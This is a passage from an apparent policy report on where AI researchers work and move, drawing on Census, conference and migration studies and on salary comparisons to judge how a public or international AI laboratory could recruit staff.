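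Younger researchers leave academia much more often. Among those under 40, the yearly rate rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. Some of them are doctoral students, who count as academics if they have published a paper and a university employs them as teaching or research assistants. A student who finishes her doctorate and joins Google therefore counts as leaving academia, even if she never planned a university career.

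After 2017, young researchers moved more often to large, established firms, which Akcigit and colleagues define as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of moves to these firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate of moves to all other firms stayed at 2.6 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change with the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that works best with huge amounts of data and compute. Part of the increase may come from the definition, because Google reached the 20-year threshold in 2018.

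### Two limits of the Census figures

"Industry" in these figures covers every employer outside higher education, except some business and computer training schools, which count as academic. An AI researcher who leaves a university for a hospital, a government institute or a non-profit such as METR has therefore moved to industry. Researchers over 45 did often move to health care. The 68 per cent is thus too high as an estimate of how many researchers work for companies.

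The definition is especially unhelpful for judging whether public institutions can compete with firms. If a new national AI institute hired 200 professors who would otherwise have gone to Google, the figures would show 200 more departures to industry.

The Census data also end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed. Anthropic was then a new company with few staff. The flow of researchers out of universities has probably grown since, because firms now spend much more, but these data cannot confirm it. They are most useful as evidence that a long-term shift was well under way before the present race began.

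### How one accepted paper changes a career

Researchers with good publication records are more likely to join leading technology companies, but it is hard to tell why. The companies may want them because of their papers, or the researchers may have already wanted to work there and chosen their topics accordingly. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a way to separate these explanations.

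One study traced the careers of about 150,000 researchers around the world by matching people who had published at 89 computer science conferences to their online professional profiles. Three years after finishing their doctorates, 5 per cent of 2005 graduates were working at one of six large firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) and 26 per cent were on the tenure track, the usual route to a permanent professorship. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11 per cent and 15 per cent.

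Miserocchi and colleagues studied the effects of publication using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases reviewers' scores and both accepted and rejected papers. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Papers with very high scores were usually accepted and those with very low scores usually rejected, but for papers in between, the decision depended a good deal on which editor handled them. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested its process in 2014 by having some papers judged twice, and the second judges rejected 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted.

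This element of luck makes rejected authors a useful comparison. Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones in reviewers' scores, age, education, earlier publications and past jobs. They also left out anyone who already worked at one of the six firms. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of those firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. Other methods gave smaller effects, and they report an overall range of 2 to 6 points. Even after this weighting, accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, so slightly better work may account for some of the difference.

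The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points by the third year, compared with about 2 points for people who already had other university jobs. The firms evidently do much of their competing before a researcher has a first permanent job. If a public laboratory waits to approach people like Hanneke until they are experienced engineers, they will have more to give up.

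Public institutions could copy firms quite cheaply by sponsoring conferences. Companies that sponsor ICLR pay between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and a chance to meet authors. Google, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025, so it is hard to separate the effect of their presence from that of their fame, but smaller companies sponsored it only in some years. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, among students and postdoctoral researchers, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working for one of these smaller sponsors within a year by about 1 percentage point, a small gain. They found no such increase for companies that sponsored only the year before or the year after.

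Acceptance also affected men and women differently. Among students and postdoctoral researchers, men became more likely to join the six firms but no more likely to get a tenure-track job. Women became about 7 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track one or two years later, with no lasting increase in employment at the firms. This group included only 728 women, so the estimates are fairly rough. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities may have been trying to hire more women. If so, a public institution can attract some of the people firms also want by deliberately recruiting them.

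The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the career data end in 2023. The results are good evidence about how large technology companies recruit young researchers, but weaker evidence about the smaller group who train frontier models today.

### What movers publish

Akcigit and colleagues also studied how a move to industry changes a researcher's work. They compared academics who left for industry with academics who moved between universities, matching them by field, age and year. They chose this comparison because people who change jobs may be more ambitious or more in demand than those who never do. They used moves between 2004 and 2018 and followed each person from three years before the move to three years after. Before the move, the two groups' output had followed similar paths.

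Three years later, the people in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than those who had stayed in academia. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points. Their patents had risen more than sixfold, but from a low base, since the chance of getting any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points. This design removes many differences between the two groups, but probably not all of them, because someone who chooses a company over another university may already have tired of writing papers.

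Miserocchi and colleagues got a similar result from different data. They compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the yearly publications of those who joined the firms had fallen by about 57 per cent relative to those of the tenure-track group. AI papers fell by 46 per cent and other computer science papers by 65 per cent. From this they estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. They call the estimate rough. It is too high if researchers publish more than usual just before a move to impress the firms, and too low if their output would have kept growing at a university.

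Even if fewer papers appear, a company may still do the research and keep the results to itself, and those results help it in the race. Miserocchi and colleagues worry most about fields such as robotics and computer security, where papers by independent researchers help to show whether products are safe.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six firms became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but that their AI papers were more often among the most cited. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that moving to industry raised a researcher's citations only temporarily. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025), found that the work of people who moved tended to become less novel and less influential. These findings can be reconciled,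 because a company with a great deal of compute can produce a few famous papers while most of its researchers publish little, and an early burst of citations can fade. However, these measures cover only the work that firms allow researchers to publish.

When a researcher leaves a company for a public institute, the increase in their publications could be a good deal smaller than the nearly threefold rise implied by reversing these numbers, because people who want to write papers are probably less likely to join a company in the first place.

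### Working in both places

Some researchers work for a university and a company at once. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021. The share of their earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent. Neither measure rose for scientists in general. The true figures for AI are probably higher, because the payroll records usually omit consulting fees.

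These figures include only people who earned most of their income from their university. When Yann LeCun became the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory, he stepped back from full-time work at New York University but kept a post there. Someone with two such jobs counts as an industry researcher if the company pays more, as it almost certainly does.

A joint post with a firm lets a university keep some of the time of a professor it would otherwise lose. Miserocchi and colleagues cite work by Daniel Yue suggesting that professors may keep producing good research while collaborating with companies. They also cite Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that when technology firms hired AI professors away, fewer of the students left behind founded start-ups. A professor on campus two days a week can still supervise some of those students.

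Researchers can also keep a connection by taking a leave of absence. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to run Google Cloud's AI work and went back in 2018. Stanford had kept a place for her, so the move was easy to reverse. A researcher who goes from a company to a public institute takes a greater risk if the company will not hold their job. Secondments would solve this, but they require the employer's consent, and the researcher would be expected to return.

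### From firms back to universities

The best numbers on movement out of companies come from a part of Miserocchi and colleagues' study in which they mainly tested whether publications predict job changes. They recorded how often researchers moved in an average year, counting only the years after each person's last degree.

| From | To | Share who moved each year |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Any company | 5.9% |
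| Universities | The six large firms | 0.64% |
| The six large firms | Universities | 0.56% |
| Other companies | Universities | 1.7% |

The yearly rates between universities and the six firms are almost equal, but universities employed far more of the people in the sample. The rates imply about 3,000 moves from universities to the six firms and only about 600 in the other direction. For all companies together, they imply roughly 28,000 moves out of universities and 12,000 back. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues also found a noticeable flow back to universities, although they inferred each move from the affiliations on papers. Researchers who join companies can therefore still return to public work, although very few leave the largest companies that way.

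These figures cover all of computer science from 2000 to 2023 and rely on what people wrote about themselves online, but they give a sense of scale. If 3,000 people can build a frontier model and they moved to universities at the same rate as the six firms' staff, universities would gain about 17 of them a year. That would be enough to help a small institute, while the loss to the companies would be negligible.

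A new public laboratory might do better, because the low rate partly reflects what universities have been able to offer. A researcher who turns down a professorship to avoid teaching and grant applications might accept a research post with a good computer. It could also do worse, since frontier researchers have more to give up than the average computer scientist in the sample.

Staff of the six firms who had published an AI paper in a given year were 0.34 percentage points more likely to move to a university the next year, an increase equal to more than half the average rate. This is only a correlation, and people who plan to return may publish to get a university job. But it suggests researchers who still publish are the easiest to recruit. A public laboratory can find them by reading conference papers. Frontier engineers whose employers keep their work secret are harder to find and have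 less to show a hiring committee.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the most encouraging example of a public body hiring from frontier companies. In February 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its progress report *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). Its website lists more than 100 technical staff alone. On either count, it grew several times over in a little more than two years, while paying much less than the companies do.

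AISI's staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* says applicants will work with former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. None of these accounts says how many people came from each place, so AISI could have ten staff from those three companies or sixty. Even sixty would be few compared with the thousands of staff that Anthropic alone has added since the end of 2024.

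The institute's best-known recruits also worked on alignment and governance at their old companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had led a team at Google DeepMind that worked on alignment for increasingly capable systems. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. Their appointments show that senior people will leave frontier firms for a government job, but neither had been in charge of making models more capable. An institute that tests AI for dangers naturally attracts people who already worried about those dangers, and their departure does little to slow a company down.

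Xander Davies, who leads the institute's efforts to break AI models' safeguards, may be a better example for supporters of a shared project. He was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His is a single case, but it fits Miserocchi and colleagues' finding that the competition is most intense at the start of a career.

How long such people stay is less clear. Some told The New York Times that they thought of the work as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. An institute of 100 people must hire about 50 a year if the average stay is two years, but only 20 if it is five. Short stays bring in more people with recent knowledge of how the companies work, but they do less than long ones to weaken a racing firm, which may have its researcher back within a couple of years.

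The institute's leadership has changed quickly, though a few changes at the top are a poor guide to how many researchers leave. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. By the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had signed their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Leung gave up her full-time post for personal reasons but became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had helped to establish the institute, which opened in November 2023, so she stayed in full-time government work for nearly three years and did not go straight back to a company.

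People also move from public bodies to companies. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, and kept the chair when he took a job at Anthropic in 2026. The safeguards against a conflict of interest lasted five days before he resigned from ARIA, Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*. Because Clifford was a chairman, not a researcher, his case matters more for trust than for the supply of talent. A company may hesitate to show its models to a public institute if it suspects that the institute's staff will soon work for a competitor.

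The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. The New York Times reported that it would receive about $10 million in 2026, whereas the British institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. The American center's most prominent early recruit was Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. Pataki and Reddel advise the European Commission to copy his appointment and Irving's, because famous scientists attract other good people. The advice is sensible, and the British institute's growth after Irving joined is consistent with it, though a large budget and early access to new models must also have helped. But Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, so the American government gained an expert without taking one from a racing company.

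### Non-profits and people who resign

The evidence on where people at non-profits worked before is anecdotal. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, spent his career mainly at the University of Montreal, so he moved from one kind of public-interest work to another. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, which shows that someone can leave a frontier company and build a respected organisation outside it. These two careers don't show how many engineers would follow.

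Some researchers leave companies without any offer from a public institution. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. The announcement drew wide public attention, according to the AI safety newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Because he had already left Anthropic, a public laboratory that hired him would weaken the racing firms only if it kept him from joining another of them, or if colleagues who shared his fears resigned because they saw that they could work elsewhere too.

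## Movement between countries

Most plans for a shared laboratory would require researchers to change countries as well as employers. The best-documented moves are between China and the United States, which together have most of the leading companies. There is much less evidence on moves to Europe, although EFAI, the laboratory that seven EU countries launched in December 2026, will depend on such moves if it wants people from American firms.

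### Chinese researchers who stayed in America

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 people for six years. They selected everyone of Chinese origin who was at an American institution in 2019 from a group of 675 authors whose papers the NeurIPS conference had accepted that year. They judged origin by the country of a person's first degree, a rough proxy that counts a Chinese citizen who went to Berkeley at 18 as American.

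By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. On average, a little over 2 per cent left each year. With a random sample of this size, the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang put the usual long-term rate for Chinese people with American doctorates at around 90 per cent, so their result is compatible with political tension having driven away nobody or quite a few people.

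Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. A public laboratory hiring from this group would compete with secure university jobs almost as often as with corporate salaries.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. His case shows that a country can lose someone who builds a serious competitor even if it keeps almost nine-tenths of its foreign researchers.

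### A smaller share of a larger group

A stay rate covers only people who have already arrived. Many of the 100 researchers chose the United States when China had little frontier research. A student who finishes a first degree in Beijing today has more choice, and if she stays there for her doctorate, the stay rate does not include her. The United States could keep every Chinese researcher it has and still attract a shrinking share of the next generation.

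The NeurIPS figures suggest this is happening. The table's 2019 column comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the other two come from the Carnegie Endowment's September 2026 study.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors who worked in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

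These numbers are imprecise. Sheehan and Zhuang give the American share for 2022 as 42 per cent, not 46, though both figures come from the same series of studies. The 2025 edition also used a much larger sample than its predecessors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that it relied on career histories researchers had entered on OpenReview, the conference's submission site, and on AI tools whose results people checked. But the change since 2019 is far too large for these differences to explain. Another count of the 2025 authors, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, also found that nearly 70 per cent of those with Chinese first degrees had remained in China. About three-fifths had continued their studies there, so most of them decided to stay before they had a doctorate.

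America probably has more Chinese AI researchers than it had in 2019, even though a typical Chinese graduate is less likely to go there. Researchers who had studied in China and worked in America made up about 16 per cent of the conference's authors in 2019. Their share in 2025 can't have exceeded about 18 per cent, because that was the share of all Chinese-origin authors outside China. It has therefore risen only slightly, if at all, but the conference has grown enormously.

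The Carnegie study also reports a ratio of 30 to 1 between the two countries, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. According to the study's note on 2022, the ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with American-origin researchers in China. It is therefore good evidence that few Americans work in China, but it can't measure how many Chinese researchers return. Some news reports make this easy to misread. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), for example, describes the "1" in the ratio as a researcher who "made the reverse move from the United States to China", which sounds like a Chinese scientist going home.

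China has few foreign researchers. Everyone who worked in China made up 41 per cent of all authors, and those who also had Chinese first degrees made up about 39 per cent, so at most about one in twenty authors working in China had taken a first degree elsewhere. The country has advanced mainly by training far more people and keeping them.

Two universities in Singapore, a possible host for a neutral laboratory, rose in the ranking of institutions by number of authors between 2022 and 2025. The National University of Singapore went from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich dropped out of the ranking, which weakens the case for a Swiss hub. Europe kept 60 per cent of the researchers it had educated, compared with 77 per cent in South Korea and 89 per cent in the United States.

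All these figures reflect earlier decisions. As IANS notes, many of the authors chose to study or work in America before the recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts, so their effects may not show for several years.

### Where DeepSeek's authors had been

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 study of DeepSeek seems at first to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found affiliations for 271 of the 356 people who had worked on DeepSeek's main papers. Of these, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

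Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and looked at where they went, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked for DeepSeek and looked at where they had been. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America, 870 stay, and 100 go home, 20 of them to the same firm. Everyone at that firm with American experience would be a returnee, even though 87 per cent of the original group stayed in America. The DeepSeek figures therefore can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in America is to return.

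The figures on DeepSeek's authors are better evidence about the supply of researchers. An international laboratory that recruited only in California and London would miss the kind of people who make up more than half of DeepSeek's traceable authors.

Johnston and Zegart also report that 13 of the authors had spent five or more years in the United States, that most of them returned, and that a longer stay did not make them more likely to remain. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a large effect, especially since all of them had worked on a Chinese company's papers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation averaged 4,108 citations, while the median for the whole group was 681. A few famous papers can raise an average a great deal, so typical members of the two groups probably differ by less.

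### Counting the people who return

Reports of scientists returning to China in 2026 mostly name individuals. By July, South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) included a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. In September, Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported more than a dozen very high-profile departures that year. Its latest example was an expert in semiconductor quality control.

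These are anecdotes, and most are not about AI. Journalists are more likely to report on a famous scientist who moves to China than on one who stays in the United States, so a longer list may reflect more interest in the subject as well as more moves. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them go back to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, but this is only one person's impression.

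The same article mentions a case much closer to the AI race, that of Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher who moved to the Chinese company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. His move shows that even people at the most sought-after firms may change countries, but he went to a competitor rather than joining a shared project. ByteDance, Ant Group and the video company Kuaishou all had booths at NeurIPS in 2025, hoping to recruit more people like him.

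Actual counts are mostly older and cover all of science. *Coming Home*, Kim's blog post for the Institute for China-America Studies, collects several. From early 2024 to late 2025, Chinese research institutions are known to have hired at least 85 scientists and engineers away from jobs in the United States, more than half of them in 2025. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2021, compared with 900 in 2010. The share who went to China rose from 48 to 67 per cent, so their number roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760.

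*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, has the longest series. It summarises a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, who used more than 600,000 papers from highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. They inferred ethnicity from names and counted ethnically Chinese authors as returnees when their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. There were 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. This method can wrongly count a Chinese American who takes a job in Shanghai as a returnee, and it misses anyone who stops publishing in those journals.

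The same summary puts the five-year stay rate for Chinese citizens with American science and engineering doctorates at about 83 per cent as of 2023, down from more than 90 per cent for those who graduated in the early 2000s. The stay rate fell only modestly even though returns rose forty-five-fold, because many more Chinese scientists were abroad by 2022 and could have gone back. Reports that mention only the increase in returns make America's loss of scientists look much worse than it is.

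Ru and colleagues found, more usefully for anyone planning a public laboratory, that scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors produced better-cited work after their first paper with a returnee. The gain in their citation score was about 8 per cent that year and about 15 per cent three years later. Even among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author, one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17 per cent. This last estimate is less secure, because an institution that is already improving may attract both returnees and better local staff. The effects were strongest in chemistry and physics and weaker or absent in the life sciences, so they may not appear in AI.

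A laboratory that recruits an experienced researcher from abroad could gain more than that person's own work. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that returning researchers bring tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. An engineer who trains large models in San Francisco would bring similar knowledge to colleagues in Geneva who had never trained one.

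### Visas, investigations and exit permits

American policy has given Chinese researchers several reasons to leave since 2018. Officials proposed or imposed restrictions on student visas, and renewals took so long that some students did not know whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors indicted scientists in cases that often collapsed. Several engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had taken and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

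Kim reports another survey, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, in which 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States and 45 per cent were avoiding federal grant applications. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, only 13 per cent actually left over a period that included most of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against espionage. The people in the two studies differ, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer a survey. Still, the gap suggests that a laboratory could overestimate how many scientists will come if it relies on expressions of interest.

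Kim reports that departures accelerated by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began. The timing suggests that the investigations drove some people out, but Chinese universities were also becoming richer and better, and the pandemic disrupted travel in both directions. Many people return for reasons that have little to do with either government. Among Chinese graduate students in America who planned to go back, the most common main reason was family reunification, given by 41 per cent. Many of them are only children with ageing parents, so a laboratory in Geneva would do little to bring them closer to their families.

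The Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for hiring people from abroad on new H-1B work visas, and by September 2026 it had proposed setting the fee at $103,265, according to Stan. A frontier AI company can afford this for an engineer it badly wants, but at a university the fee could exceed a postdoctoral researcher's first-year salary. The rule may therefore strengthen firms' advantage over public institutions inside the United States.

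The American fee on new H-1B visas could help or hurt laboratories in other countries. It may send able graduates to Europe or Canada because no American employer will pay to bring them in. But it also gives foreigners who already work in America a reason not to leave. Secondments are supposed to be easy to reverse, but a researcher with an H-1B visa who took a two-year post in Geneva might need a new visa to return, and her old firm might have to pay the fee.

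China makes leaving harder. Since early 2026 it has required some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before they travel abroad. Bloomberg reported in September that the authorities had begun to apply the requirement to some of the specialists' spouses and children, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), relaying the report in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether the requirement covers every restricted specialist's family. Officials grew more worried after the American company Meta bought the Chinese AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, according to a fuller account of the Bloomberg report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), *Побоюються витоку технологій*. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal.

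General rules that took effect on 15 September are broader as written. They let the authorities stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken regulations on importing or exporting technology and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP, the newspaper's source, that outsiders would not know how broadly China meant to apply the rules until there were cases.

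The most sought-after Chinese researchers cannot accept a job at an international laboratory unless Beijing gives them permission to leave, and it could also call them back. If China were a member of the laboratory, its government might give permission as part of the agreement, but it would then choose which of its researchers took part. A European laboratory without China would have no such agreement.

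The curbs may also encourage young Chinese researchers to leave, which Beijing does not want. Bloomberg suggests that Chinese specialists with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or go. A 24-year-old who expects to need a permit at 34 may want to leave before she becomes important. This gives foreign laboratories another reason to recruit young researchers, whom large companies are also most successful at attracting.

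### Applications to Europe and arrivals

The European Union has tested whether public money can attract scientists from abroad. Its Choose Europe for Science programme, which covers every field, began in May 2025 with €500 million. On 3 December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen added €700 million for research grants, bringing the total to €1.85 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU* (2026).

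The EU's main postdoctoral fellowships, the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, received a record 21,627 applications in 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. Applications from outside the European research system rose by 149 per cent and made up more than 40 per cent of the total. The European Research Council's Starting Grants, for scientists setting up their first teams, drew 7,710 candidates in the latest round, 60 per cent more than before. Applications for these grants from outside the EU and its partner countries rose by only 41.5 per cent. If these two increases cover the same period, most of the additional candidates were already in Europe, and the share from outside fell.

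The number of people who have moved, or plan to, is much smaller. In the previous round of Starting Grants, 4,807 people applied and 421 succeeded, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists* (2026). Twenty-one of the winners (5 per cent) will relocate to Europe, all from the United States and Canada, compared with 11 the year before.

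The ERC's Advanced Grants, which go to established scientists, show the same pattern. Applications from outside Europe rose from 44 in 2024 to 164 in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *EU awards €838m in research grants as demand rises* reports that 13 of the winners were based outside Europe. Seven of them used an extra payment of up to €2 million that Choose Europe offers for setting up a laboratory. The other six did not, so the payment was probably not the deciding factor for them.

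The two competitions together account for 34 people. If a tenth of them worked on AI, which is only a guess, Europe would have gained three or four AI researchers.

More researchers may come through other routes. In October the EU added money for over 700 more fellows and doctoral researchers, according to the European Commission's *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026). Member states have set up more than 110 schemes, and about 30 of these have already selected more than 1,500 researchers, though some may not have arrived yet. Only 340 of them were selected through schemes that governments launched or strengthened in 2025 to attract people from abroad.

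The EU's research programme for 2026 and 2027 sets aside €240 million for European Research Area Chairs, which help institutions hire leading scientists, and €90 million for using AI in areas such as materials, farming and healthcare, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025). Little of this money is for building AI, so EFAI would be more relevant to researchers who want to train frontier models.

Canada announced a programme of AI chairs in 2017, and Abu Dhabi founded a university devoted to AI and hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. The number of chair holders or professors is a poor measure of how well these schemes attract or keep researchers, because a chair in Toronto may go to someone who already worked there and had no plans to leave. A fair test would compare people who received offers with similar people who did not, and follow both groups for several years, including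 those who moved to companies.

Europe has fewer AI researchers abroad to call home than its politicians sometimes suggest. *Is America's loss really Europe's gain?* (Candelon, Cavin and Zuluaga Martínez, 2025) estimates that about 60 per cent of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers work in the United States and that a fifth of those, about 240 people, come from continental Europe. At companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, fewer than one in a hundred AI specialists took a first degree in the EU. The figures come from an opinion article by consultants whose employers have worked for some of the companies it mentions, but the shortage of Europeans is large enough that modest errors would not change the conclusion.

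Pay would also be a problem. Candelon and colleagues find that European associate professors earn half as much as those at top American institutions, after adjusting for the cost of living. Chinese researchers have accepted larger pay cuts to go home. Lee says that pay packages in Silicon Valley are often two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies, but that returnees may find frontier work in China and escape the prejudice that limits their promotion in America. An Indian engineer moving to Paris would not be going home, so the work would have to be a stronger attraction.

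Candelon and colleagues report that 85 per cent of the foreigners in technical AI jobs at leading American laboratories come from China or India, and advise Europe to recruit there. This advice is difficult for a bloc laboratory, because if its members shut out Chinese citizens to protect their secrets, they will exclude many of the people most able to do the work.

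## What persuades a researcher to join a shared project

Companies can nearly always pay an AI researcher more than a public laboratory can, so the laboratory must decide how much of the difference to make up in money and what to offer instead of the rest. Economists have studied the pay discount, the salary that someone gives up for another feature of a job, such as freedom to publish. If researchers accept large discounts, a shared project could afford to hire them even in competition with the richest companies.

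### Salaries and offers

In the Census records that Akcigit and colleagues used, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of earnings in industry made $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001 (all figures in 2015 dollars). At the same percentile in academia, earnings rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between industry and academia grew by about 400 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for scientists in general.

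Most researchers earn far less than this in either sector. Between 2011 and 2021, men who did AI research averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The academic averages are low partly because they include doctoral students.

The most useful estimate for a recruiter compares AI academics who left for industry with those who moved to another university. Three years later, those in industry earned 63 per cent more. For scientists in general, the difference was 23 per cent. However, the people who left for industry may have been the ones with the best prospects of high pay, and all of them had moved by 2018.

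Offers have grown much larger since then. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, cite a report that Meta offered $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. They also describe "reverse-acquihires", in which a technology company hires a start-up's leading staff without buying the start-up.

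One spectacular offer is weak evidence of ordinary pay, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that ordinary pay is also very high. The company spent about $3 billion on staff in the first half of 2026, when it had at most about 5,300 employees. That is an average of more than $1 million a year per employee, including sales staff. Some of this cost may be shares, whose value can fall. The Census figures, by contrast, leave out stock options that employees have not yet used, so they probably understated top pay even in 2021.

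Companies also focus their recruiting on particular researchers. Sanders and Schneier cite a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to join industry the next year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. That figure combines the effects of youth and success, so neither effect is that large by itself.

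### The cost of paying 300 people more

Suppose a public laboratory employs 300 researchers on $150,000 each, a payroll of $45 million a year. It could raise their pay by the 63 per cent that academics typically gain by moving to industry, or try to close the pay gap at the 99th percentile, which is about $1.55 million per person ($1.94 million minus $392,000). The table also includes Meta's reported offer of $62.5 million a year. The last column shows how long Anthropic took to spend the same amount on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at about $49 million a day.

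| What the laboratory does | Extra cost per person | Extra cost for 300 people | Time for Anthropic to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 63% to salaries | $94,500 | $28 million | 14 hours |
| Closes the gap at the 99th percentile | $1.55 million | $464 million | 9 days |
| Matches Meta's reported offer | $62 million | $19 billion | Just over a year |

A laboratory would not need to pay all 300 people like the top 1 per cent. Closing the top pay gap for 30 of them and adding 63 per cent to the pay of the other 270 would cost about $72 million more a year. Prices have risen since 2015 and AI pay has risen much faster, so the cost today would be higher, perhaps several times higher, but still small compared with the cost of frontier compute.

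A government that can afford to train frontier models can also afford to pay the people who train them. This is harder for a smaller laboratory. EFAI, the European laboratory, has roughly €200 million a year apart from its public chip time. Frontier salaries totalling $72 million would take about a third of that, and the engineers would have no frontier model to work on.

Very high salaries also cause trouble inside a public institution. The 270 researchers on ordinary pay would work beside 30 who earned several times as much, and ministers would have to defend those salaries to nurses and teachers. A government could still pay more, but these objections give it good reason to find out what else researchers value.

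### What freedom to publish is worth

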